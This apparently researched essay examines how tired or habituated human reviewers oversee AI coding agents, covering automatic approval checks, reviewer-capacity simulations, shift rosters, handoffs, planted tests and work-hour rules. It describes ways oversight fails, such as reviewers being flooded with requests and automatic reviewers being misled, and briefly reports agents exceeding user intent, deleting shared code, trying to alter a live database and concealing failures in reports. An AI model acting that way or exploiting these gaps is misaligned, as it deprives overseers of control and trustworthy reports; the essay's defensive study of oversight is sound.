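Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Fading alertness doesn't explain the second figure well, because it should only have returned people to their usual level, and participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round caught 39%. The second group contained only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The paper's overall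 rate after a visible failure also implies 14 catches, but the two groups total 13. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, chance could easily explain the difference.

The participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and watches that measured heart rate and breathing. Neither reliably showed whether someone was about to miss a defect. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners caught 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

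Supervision can work better than these results suggest. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites with manipulative designs, such as misleading buttons. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Similarly, a person approving an agent's database command might judge the command itself well but not ask what else depends on the table it affects.

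### Reviewers over several months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for changes over a longer period, using public records of pull requests (proposed code changes that someone has to review). Their 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, and together they had submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months.

Reviewers approved 30.1% of agents' pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. They also wrote about a fifth fewer comments on the code by the end. Over the same months, approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation.

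Better code would produce the same pattern, and the agents received updates during the study. Yu and colleagues found that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which they take as a sign of reduced effort. But a comment usually records a problem or a question, so reviewers who find fewer of these in better code will also approve more and comment less.

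The study also fitted a model to each reviewer, with the number of earlier reviews and the date as predictors, to try to separate the effect of experience from that of the passage of time. Both predictors rise together for any one person, and half the reviewers had submitted 17 reviews or fewer, which is too few to separate the two effects reliably. Without a record of which approved changes later proved faulty, the study can't show whether reviewers were becoming careless or correctly learning that the agents had improved.

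Reviewers also took longer to respond, with the typical delay rising from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that was probably waiting time. The records include how many reviews each reviewer had done, but not how long they spent reading or had been at work.

Many users deal with repeated requests by approving them in advance. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing Anthropic data. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

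This is a reasonable way to work if users notice trouble in time, but the data do not show whether they do. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic text in The Greek Courier, 2026) adds that some of the shift may come from users changing the default settings to give the agent more independence as they learn what it can do.

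Approving actions in advance has risks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had run with automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had not told the user enough to make a decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains. Even a well-rested reviewer would have trouble judging that request without opening the script. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often reviewers prevented one.

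### Automatic review as a substitute

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by having another AI model make most approval decisions. Anthropic's check sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a second stage reasons about the flagged cases. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to take over.

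When Anthropic first described the system, it reported that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For instance, it could treat a general request to clean up a piece of work as permission to overwrite that work's history.

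Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Another model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages depend on how many sessions were flagged. For example, if serious harm occurred in 10 of every 10,000 sessions in both modes, and the safety systems flagged those 10 among 160 manual sessions and 420 auto-mode sessions per 10,000, the shares would still be 6.3% and 2.4%.

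OpenAI uses a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a typical 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found another way forward after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The share of actions escalated to a person therefore fell from 7.2% to 0.03%.

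OpenAI also ran the automatic reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This suggests the reviewer would seldom block requests that users would approve, but the agreement rate doesn't measure whether either was right. A harmful request that both approved raises the rate, and one that only the reviewer stopped lowers it. On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went too far in pursuit of the user's goal. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers managed to mislead it, and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

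The case for automatic review of routine commands is strong. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had run, and sleep loss does not affect it. It can also use the record of the whole session, including what happened before a change of shift. In the opening example, the command that pointed the billing system at the table would still be in that record at 3 a.m., although the check might not connect it with the deletion.

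Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the reviewer in that example has to make this kind of decision. With automatic review, she would get far fewer requests and could read each one properly. But she would not have followed the thousands of actions that led up to it, so even if she had been at work all night, she would be much like a doctor who has just come on duty and is seeing a patient for the first time.

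### The claim that oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that boredom with prompts is only part of the problem. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. A machine that does most of a job leaves its operator with only the rare and difficult cases, while taking away the practice needed to handle them. The operator also loses track of what the machine is doing, so when it fails she has to work out the situation before she can act.

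Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents could make this worse over time. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage close reading. They present this loop as a possibility and do not cite a case where anyone has observed all of it.

The most relevant evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026), a study of developers who use software agents. The developers planned work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results, but they found its code hard to review and took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, a mistake many of Dissanayake's participants also made. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed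 weaker connectivity between brain regions. But writing an essay with help is a different task from checking someone else's work, and reduced connectivity during a task doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

The claim combines two harms that have different remedies. Attention that fades during a session should recover after a break. A break will not restore skills that fade over months, so a reviewer would need to keep doing some of the work herself. Anthropic's experiment provides evidence of the first harm, but there is little evidence of the second among people who oversee agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who often delegated work to agents caught about as many defects as those who rarely did, though with 36 people they could have missed a moderate difference.

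One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine offers results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Dissanayake's experiment gives the objection some support, since participants improved between the two halves of a single session, once they had seen their results. But most reviewers never find out which of their approvals were mistakes, so they have less chance to learn.

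Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface can make up for an exhausting session. Automatic review supports the case for tools better than clearer explanations do, because it has succeeded in removing most of the requests. But it does nothing to maintain the reviewer's skills, and may even speed up their loss by giving her less practice.

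For now, a person or another system has to check what agents do. Mitchell and colleagues answer a last objection, that well-aligned agents will not need human oversight. They reply that nobody has built such agents yet, and that training on people's preferences depends on the judgement of the same people whose attention is failing. Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour, which includes deleting shared copies of code after misreading an instruction and attempting to change a live database.

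### A simulated reviewer with limited capacity

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, sending her more requests could make the whole system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for her first *C* requests and then gets steadily worse. Her chance of catching a harmful action is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

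where load is the number of requests she has reviewed so far. With a capacity of 25, her reliability at the 40th request is 1 − 0.02 × 15, or 70%. It reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th and stays there.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. A language model gave each action a risk score, and the simulation sent every action above a chosen score to the reviewer. The rest ran without review. Harmful actions could get through if the model scored them too low or if the reviewer was too tired to catch them.

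| Reviewer's capacity (*C*) | Best escalation rate | Harmful actions that get through at the best rate | Harmful actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending the reviewer everything is worse than sending her about two-thirds. But this result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. The simulation is useful for showing what such a curve would imply, but it is not evidence that real reviewers follow it.

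Turan alone decided which of the 125 actions were harmful, and counted 83 as needing approval or blocking. Harmful requests are probably much rarer at a real approval gate. Other people might well label the actions differently, since three language-model "reviewers" with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about them.

The rarity of harmful requests strengthens the argument for filtering if the automatic filter is good. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful and spread evenly. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees every request misses about 76% of the harmful ones. If a filter sends the reviewer only 60 requests, including eight of the ten harmful ones, about 37% of the harmful requests get through, including the two the filter missed. Turan's own filter was far less accurate and had to escalate nearly every safe action to avoid missing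 any harmful ones.

The result also depends on having one reviewer who never recovers. If five reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, split the 125 actions equally, they would catch everything in this model, and sending them every action would be the safest policy. Like the laboratory experiments on fatigue, the simulation leaves out reviewers' knowledge of the case, so it can't show whether a tired reviewer who knows the case is better than a fresh one who doesn't.

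The available measurements also differ from the curve. Turan's curve starts with a perfect reviewer, while Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Their catch rate later fell to 5%, which is close to the proportional drop the curve predicts for a capacity of around 15. Mammogram readers' performance hardly declined over 200 cases. A company that used a capacity estimated from one of these groups could badly misjudge its own reviewers. Turan also points out that someone could deliberately use a large volume of requests to weaken a reviewer's attention.

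### Learning when to ask a tiring expert

Turan's filter uses the same cut-off score all day. A system could instead save the reviewer's attention for the cases where it helps most. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called FALCON, for sorting images into categories. For each image, it decides whether to use an AI model's answer or ask a human expert, based on the image and how many cases the expert has already handled.

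The expert is simulated. Her accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls slowly, then quickly, and levels off at a minimum. In one example with a run of 200 images, she starts at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% after ten cases, and falls to 85% by the 75th case and about 72% by the 100th. Only images sent to her add to her fatigue, and she recovers fully between runs, as if she had slept.

FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated runs. Training rewards it for each correct answer and penalizes it for sending the expert more or fewer cases than the limits allow. Each request makes the expert slightly worse at later ones, so the reward favors saving her for images that the AI model is likely to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods at every division of work between the expert and the AI model. It also worked with experts who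 tired faster or slower than those it had trained with.

The comparison favours FALCON because the simulated expert's accuracy changes, while the earlier methods assume it stays constant. Even the unfamiliar experts followed the same general curve. The simulated expert is also equally likely to misjudge easy and hard images, whereas the radiology evidence suggests that night work may do more harm on difficult scans. FALCON also counts every mistake equally, which would be a bad rule for a reviewer who could let an agent delete a database by missing a problem but would only cause a delay by raising a false alarm.

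Still, the basic idea could apply to approval gates, where a system could hold back minor requests as a reviewer's queue grows. To do this well, the system would need a fatigue curve from real reviewers. It would also need to account for factors such as time of day, because a reviewer at 4 a.m. may be less alert than one at 4 p.m. who has handled the same number of requests.

### Measurements that are missing

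No published study appears to report how often people miss harmful agent actions by hour of shift, time of day or hours awake. Turan knew of no fatigue curve for people reviewing agents' actions when he published his simulation in June 2026. Anthropic's experiment, published two months later, came close, but it measured the number of earlier requests rather than time. Interviews with security analysts, who do similar work around the clock, have not provided these rates either.

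People already work with agents long enough for fatigue to matter. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. O'Reilly's *Burnout and Cognitive Debt* repeats programmer Steve Yegge's advice to work with agents for at most four or five hours a day, but that is one person's judgement about burnout, not a measurement of how long people can review reliably.

Handoffs between reviewers are just as poorly studied. In every agent experiment described here, the same person worked on a task from start to finish. Nobody seems to have tested whether a rested reviewer who takes over halfway through an agent's work catches more mistakes than the tired reviewer she replaces.

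The first gap would not be hard to fill. If Anthropic's experiment had randomly assigned half of its 1,053 testers to work by day and half by night, it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 11%. It could also have added a question about when testers had last slept.

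## What the findings imply for a reviewer roster

Nobody has run a trial of reviewers' shifts, so a company drawing up a roster has to rely on evidence from hospitals, laboratories and other round-the-clock workplaces. How much of the hospital evidence applies depends on which parts of hospital work are like reviewing.

### How far the hospital comparison holds

Like residents, reviewers work at night, see few serious problems among many routine cases, and hand over unfinished work. The findings about sleep and the body clock should apply to them with little change, but those about shift length and handoffs need more care to apply.

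Hospitals have to staff the night, so all four trials of doctors' schedules compared ways of doing so, and none could test leaving the work until morning. An agent can often wait, so a company may not have to choose between night schedules. Many agents already stop often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Pausing also makes the old finding that patients came to more harm under a covering doctor less relevant, because a covering reviewer who doesn't understand a request can leave it for the colleague who does. But an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between databases may do more damage by waiting than by carrying on.

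The evidence from hospital wards about lost information applies less to people who supervise agents, because the agent's log keeps every command. On a ward, a doctor who forgets to mention that a patient has needed more oxygen every hour may be the only person who noticed the trend. However, a record can go unread. The anaesthetist who broke a spinal drain hadn't opened the chart that contained the plan. The log also leaves out what the reviewer was thinking. It shows that she approved the billing change at ten o'clock, but not that she meant the change to last only until morning.

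Requests are easier to share out than patients. If forty agents stop at 2 a.m., software can send their requests to whoever is free, but a ward can't easily borrow a doctor for an hour. The ROSTERS finding that better-rested residents with more patients made more errors is therefore a weaker argument against short shifts for reviewers, provided that the company has people to spare. But splitting a single agent's requests among reviewers would be a mistake. If three reviewers took them in turn, two of them wouldn't know what the third had learned about, say, a billing table.

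Residents also do most of the work themselves. In the Boston trial, medication errors made up nearly three-quarters of interns' serious errors, and many medication errors are slips in carrying out a task. A reviewer instead errs by overlooking someone else's mistake, so the error rates in the Boston and ROSTERS trials are a poor guide to how often reviewers will err. Radiologists' work is closer to a reviewer's, and their results suggest that long daytime sessions do little harm and night work does somewhat more.

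### The best shift length in a simple model

Suppose a company keeps one reviewer on duty at all times and has to choose a shift length of *L* hours. The numbers in the calculation below are invented for illustration.

- After *t* hours on duty, the reviewer misses harmful actions at a rate of *a* + *bt* an hour. Here *a* is the rate when she starts, and *b* is how much it rises with each hour.
- Over a whole shift, this adds up to *aL* + *bL*²/2 misses.
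- There are 24/*L* shifts a day, so the daily total is 24*a* + 12*bL*.
- Each handoff causes *h* further misses because of lost information. With 24/*L* handoffs a day, that adds 24*h*/*L*.

The expected number of misses a day is therefore

24*a* + 12*bL* + 24*h*/*L*

Longer shifts increase the second term and reduce the third. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, at *L* = √(2*h*/*b*). If *b* is 0.01 and *h* is 0.32 (about one extra miss for every three handoffs), the best shift is √64 = 8 hours.

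| Shift length | Daily misses from tiring | Daily misses from handoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.48 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| 6 hours | 0.72 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| 8 hours | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| 12 hours | 1.44 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| 16 hours | 1.92 | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| 24 hours | 2.88 | 0.32 | 3.20 |

In the table, shifts of six to twelve hours come within about 8% of the minimum sum, while 24-hour shifts are 67% above it. Nobody has measured *b* or *h* for reviewers, but misjudging their ratio would have a limited effect. A company that got the ratio wrong by a factor of four would choose shifts of four or sixteen hours instead of eight, which would raise the sum by 25%.

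Better handoffs make shorter shifts more attractive. If *h* falls by half, to 0.16, the best shift drops to about 5.7 hours. But most of the benefit comes from the better handoffs, which reduce the sum from 1.92 to 1.44 even with eight-hour shifts. Shortening the shifts to 5.7 hours reduces it only to 1.36. With worse handoffs (an *h* of 0.72), twelve hours would be best. If newcomers caught more problems than they caused, *h* would be negative and the formula would make the shortest possible shifts best, which is a sign that it is no longer useful.

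Shift length may also matter less than other things a company could change. Moving from twelve-hour to eight-hour shifts prevents 0.16 misses a day in this example. A measure that cut every kind of miss by a tenth would prevent at least 0.21 a day without changing the shifts.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula ignores the time of day. The laboratory experiments found that long wakefulness does more harm during the body's night, so it matters when a shift starts. The night-time low would not affect the best shift length if it added the same number of misses however long the reviewer had been at work, because someone has to be on duty at 4 a.m. whatever the roster. The hours from 3 to 7 a.m. are the ninth to twelfth of a twelve-hour shift that starts at 7 p.m., but the fifth to eighth of an eight-hour shift that starts at 11 p.m. A reviewer on the later shift may have been awake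 for less time, but only if she slept in the afternoon or evening.

The formula also assumes that everyone starts each shift fully rested. It would give eight-hour shifts the same rating whether people had eight or sixteen hours off between them, although eight hours leaves little time for sleep after travel and meals.

Attention also doesn't decline in a straight line. In Mackworth's clock test, most of the drop came within the first hour, and alternating watching with rest prevented it. Anthropic's testers had a much lower catch rate after 50 requests. Both patterns are reasons to prefer breaks and shorter queues to shorter shifts. A formula that counts only hours on duty can't represent either pattern, and it treats the number of requests as fixed. If a company shortened everyone's working week without hiring, *a* and *b* would both probably rise, because each reviewer would have a longer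 queue.

### How many people one post needs

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave. If each person is away for eight weeks a year because of holidays, illness and training, the company needs five.

Overlapping shifts require more staff. Eight-hour shifts have three handoffs a day, so an hour's overlap at each adds 21 hours a week, for a total of 189. Covering those hours takes 4.7 people before allowing for leave and about 5.6 after. With twelve-hour shifts, the same overlap adds 14 hours a week, and coverage takes about 4.6 people before leave. Cutting the overlap to fifteen minutes on eight-hour shifts adds only about five hours a week, but that might be too short if several agents are running.

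If a company ran the eight-hour roster and its overlaps with four people, each would have to work about 56 hours in every week they were not on leave, so the staff would be more tired despite the shorter shifts. The Boston researchers avoided this by adding a fourth intern, and a company that shortens its shifts should likewise budget for extra staff.

### Moving work away from the night

Three offices eight time zones apart could cover the whole day with every reviewer working in daylight. Each office would have 56 hours a week to cover, or 1.4 full-time jobs, and would need at least two people so that they could have days off. The total of six is close to what one city needs. This arrangement has the same number of handoffs as eight-hour shifts in one city, and one more a day than twelve-hour shifts.

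The main drawback of daytime offices in different cities is that people hand over by video or in writing to colleagues they may never have met. An advantage over a single city is that a reviewer who finishes at 5 p.m. will be awake for most of the next shift, so her colleague can phone to ask why the billing system uses that table. A reviewer who finishes a night shift at 7 a.m. will soon be asleep. What is known about the body clock strongly supports daytime offices, but no one has compared them with a night shift for this kind of work.

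A smaller company could hold risky actions until morning and let the agent carry on overnight with work that needs no approval. If reviewers covered only 7 a.m. to 11 p.m., with an hour's overlap in mid-afternoon, the post would need three people instead of 4.7, before allowing for leave.

Amazon Web Services recommends a version of this in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, which sorts actions by risk. An agent can read data on its own, needs one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes, and faces stricter checks before it deletes data, moves money or contacts outsiders. If no reviewer answers in time, the system usually blocks the action, though it may send the request to someone else instead. The guidance includes no test results, but blocking is the safer default for a deletion request that nobody has reviewed.

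Holding requests overnight leaves the morning reviewer with a full queue, and an action that was safe at 3 a.m. may not be safe at 8 a.m. because other people and agents have changed things since. She should have the agent check the current state before she approves a request that has waited overnight.

Someone still has to be on call for emergencies. A person who has just woken up is in poor condition to approve an unfamiliar command, but she can usually stop an agent and leave it stopped. A company could limit the person on call to that decision and leave approvals to people who are fully awake. It would also have to make sure stopping is safe, for example by having the agent move records in small batches that it can undo.

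### Fewer requests and more breaks

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents working faster than people can check them, and warns that this can go on unnoticed long before anything fails. An hourly cap on requests would prevent the worst saturation.

The right cap is hard to set. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who caught a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task. At that pace a reviewer could handle five requests an hour. But those participants were checking and repairing code, while a request to restart a test server takes seconds to judge, so a cap on high-risk requests would make more sense than one on all requests. Turan's simulation also supports some limit, since sending a tiring reviewer every request was less safe than sending her about two-thirds of them. But its fatigue curve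 was assumed, so it can't be used to set the number.

A cap on each reviewer's workload works only if the excess actions go to another reviewer or wait. If the system approved them automatically, anyone who wanted to get a harmful action through could flood the queue first.

The company can also reduce the number of review requests, for example by choosing agents partly by how much checking they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

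Another way is to let a reviewer approve a routine operation once for all future cases. AWS advises limiting each such approval to a specific command or resource and excluding high-risk operations. It also recommends sorting requests by risk with fixed rules rather than a language model, because text that an agent has read could mislead the model into rating a dangerous action as safe. Fixed rules are easier to predict, but a rule about deletions would treat an unused table the same as one that the billing system started using at ten o'clock. For high-risk actions, a company could use both fixed rules and a language model, and send a request to a person if either flags it.

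Mitchell and colleagues suggest having agents finish a logical unit of work before submitting it all for review. This cuts interruptions and makes it easier to see how the actions fit together. It suits undeployed code, but not a series of changes to a live database, where the first change could do damage before anyone reviews the batch.

Breaks are the cheapest option. Half an hour of rest for every half hour of watching, as in Mackworth's experiment, would require twice the staff, but the mammogram readers did well with far less rest. A reviewer at an approval gate could reasonably start with a ten- or fifteen-minute break every hour or two and adjust it based on her results. If nobody can cover for her, the agents can wait. Breaks will do little for a reviewer who has been awake for 20 hours, though, because she needs sleep.

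### Handing over a running agent

A written handoff for agents could borrow from I-PASS, but the most useful contents would be different. The log already contains what each agent has done. The outgoing reviewer needs to add what the log lacks:

- what each agent is trying to achieve, and how far it has got
- temporary changes that are still in force, and when they should end
- requests that are waiting, and her doubts about any of them
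- things that nobody should approve before a certain time or event
- signs that would justify stopping the agent

An agent could draft the list of temporary changes, but the reviewer should check the draft against the log because agents' reports sometimes conceal failures.

Even a good note can fail, as the chart did in the spinal drain case, if the next person doesn't read it at the moment it matters. Software can do better than a chart, because the reviewer who approves the billing change at ten o'clock could attach a warning to the table that would appear with any later request to delete the table. This would cover requests that arrive after she has gone home, which are the hardest case for an ordinary handoff. She would still have to realise at ten o'clock that the change might matter later.

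The company could also pause the agents for 15 minutes at each handoff so that nothing changes while the two reviewers talk, which isn't possible when doctors hand off patients.

### A second reviewer for irreversible actions

If a fresh reviewer misses 6.7% of harmful requests, as in the earlier invented example, and a second, equally good reviewer makes independent mistakes, both will miss only 0.45%, or about one in 220. If either can block an action, they will also hold up 13% of harmless requests instead of 6.7%. That would be too many for routine work but acceptable for the few irreversible actions.

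Two reviewers' mistakes are probably related, because both read the same summary from the same agent and each may rely on the other to check it properly. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the automatic check also blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). The commands that the check missed were also harder for people to catch. Mistakes may overlap even more between two people who see the same screen.

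The overlap would shrink if the second reviewer decided before learning the first one's answer. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that single reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They also recommend that nobody who benefits from an agent's output approve it, so the engineer waiting for the migration to finish should not be the second reviewer.

Keeping two reviewers on duty at all times takes 8.4 people, before allowing for leave. It is much cheaper to hold irreversible actions until two people are present anyway. The overlap between shifts is a natural time because the outgoing reviewer knows what happened during the night and the incoming reviewer has slept. The outgoing reviewer is at her most tired then, so she should explain the history and the incoming reviewer should make the final decision. If there are so many of these actions that they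 would crowd out the rest of the handoff, the company should move them to a quieter hour of the day.

### Planted test cases

A planted test case is a known bad action that the company puts into a reviewer's queue to see whether she catches it. The system must not carry out the action even if she approves it, as in Anthropic's experiment.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence, however, because a reviewer who catches 80% of tests and sees three in a shift will miss at least one on about half of her shifts. One miss might be a reasonable trigger for a fifteen-minute break, but not for retraining.

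Tests are more informative when a company pools them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% in the first half of a shift to 60% in the second, the company needs about 80 tests in each half. One post would produce these in about four weeks, with one test in each half of every eight-hour shift. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 80%, takes about 200 tests in each half, or nearly ten weeks. The results would describe the team as a whole, since only five or six people would have taken the tests.

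The same method could estimate the unknown quantities in the shift-length formula. Tests of equal difficulty at different hours of the shift would show how quickly misses increase, which is *b*. To estimate *h*, the company would need tests that are dangerous only because of something that happened on the previous shift, like the deletion of the billing table. It could then compare how often newcomers and the original reviewer catch them. It should also vary when shifts start, or it will not be able to separate the effect of hours on duty from the effect of time of night.

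Tests might improve performance as well as measure it. The more promising benefit is feedback, because most reviewers never learn which of their approvals were mistakes, and with a test they can find out at once. Tests also make bad requests less rare, which could help because people miss more targets when targets are rare, but a few tests would have little effect. If one real request in 100 is bad, reviewers would have to see about ten tests for every 100 real requests before one in ten was bad, and at that rate people in Wolfe's experiment still missed 16% of targets.

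One risk is that reviewers will learn to recognise the tests, especially if the tests are cruder than real problems. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who expected that would have a reason to reject anything that looked like a test, which would raise the catch rate without making real problems easier to spot.

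AWS recommends recording who reviewed each action, when the request arrived and when the reviewer answered. Even without tests, a company could use these records to check whether reviewers spend less time on each request towards the end of a shift while approving just as many, though it couldn't tell from them whether the approvals were right.

### Limits for nuclear plants and control towers

Some industries where people monitor machines around the clock already have legal limits on working hours. *§ 26.205 Work hours*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), sets them for nuclear plant staff in certain safety-related jobs. An older and much shorter rule in the same regulations covers air traffic controllers in towers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs most American controllers, has agreed with their union on longer rest periods than that rule requires.

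| | Nuclear plant staff | Tower controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time at work | 16 hours in any 24, and 26 in any 48 | 10 hours in a row |
| Weekly limit | 72 hours in any 7 days | 24 hours off in every 7 days |
| Rest between shifts | 10 hours, or 8 when a crew changes schedule | 10 hours, and 12 after a midnight shift |
| Longer rest | 34 hours in any 9 days | no further rule |

The rules on days off make the nuclear limits stricter than they first appear. Operators on twelve-hour shifts must average at least two and a half days off a week, so they can average at most 54 hours of work. Operators on eight-hour shifts need to average only one day off, which allows 48 hours. Plants may instead keep average hours to 54 a week. Under either option, a plant can use long shifts occasionally but can't base its roster on them.

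Two of the rules for plants would suit reviewers. A plant may leave shift handoffs out of the hours it counts, so nobody has to rush them to stay within the limits. Plants must also compare people's actual hours and performance every year, and use overtime waivers to judge whether they have enough staff. However, up to about half an hour of unscheduled phone work from home doesn't count as an interruption to a rest break. That would be a poor rule for on-call reviewers, because a half-hour approval at 3 a.m. could ruin the night's sleep.

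The nuclear rule covers only some plant workers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*, the original petition would have covered many more, but industry representatives objected that some of them were very unlikely to cause an accident. For example, a tired engineer might miscalculate the load on an emergency generator, but a second engineer has to check the figures and a third person has to approve them. On that reasoning, the hours of people who review agents' actions need limits, because often nobody checks their decisions.

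Air traffic control shows how staffing can undo a rest rule. After a series of near collisions on runways, an expert panel that included Charles Czeisler, from the Boston and ROSTERS trials, examined controllers' fatigue. CNN's *FAA to increase time off between air traffic controller shifts* (2024) reported that controllers could start a shift as little as eight hours after the last one, and that many worked six-day weeks. The panel advised basing rest on the time of night a shift falls. In response, the FAA (2024) ordered ten hours off before any shift and twelve before a midnight shift. In July 2024, an agreement between the FAA and the union added twelve hours off after midnight shifts and limits on consecutive overtime (FAA, 2024).

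A year later, the FAA and the union suspended the requirement for twelve hours of rest before midnight shifts for the 2026 schedules, leaving ten. The union's president explained in NATCA's *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025) that facilities did not have enough staff to apply the rule. According to FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*, which put the shortage at roughly 3,000 controllers, the FAA said ten hours was in line with "industry rest standards".

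A minimum of ten hours off between shifts allows a controller to finish at 1 p.m. and start again at 11 p.m. If she got up at 5 a.m. and could not sleep in the afternoon, she will have been awake for 26 hours by 7 a.m. the next day, without breaking any rule or working a shift longer than eight hours.

The 2025 agreement left the 2027 schedules to later talks. In October 2026 the FAA and the union agreed on a pay rise tied to time tracking and to scheduling guidelines based on expected traffic. *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* (Ryan, 2026) mentions no change to rest. The FAA hired a record 2,235 trainees in the 2026 financial year, so it may eventually have enough people to restore the twelve hours of rest.

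Staffing and negotiation shaped these limits as much as research did, so the exact numbers are not evidence of what is safe. A company would do better to copy their combination of a maximum shift, a minimum rest and a limit over a longer period, because a cap on shift length alone would have allowed the controller's 26 hours.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring, credit and policing. An agent that moves a company's customer records to a new database would probably not qualify.

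The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers of high-risk systems to make it possible for overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The article does not mention fatigue, working hours or workload. Its closest provision to a roster rule covers systems that identify people from biometric data, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

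The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations remain free to decide how to organise their staff. A reviewer alone at 4 a.m. with 140 requests arguably lacks the necessary support, but this isn't stated in the article, and a company could comply with its wording while running 24-hour shifts.

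Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt until their designs change significantly. A duty to support staff's understanding of AI has applied since February 2025, but the same regulation weakened it, so employers no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level.

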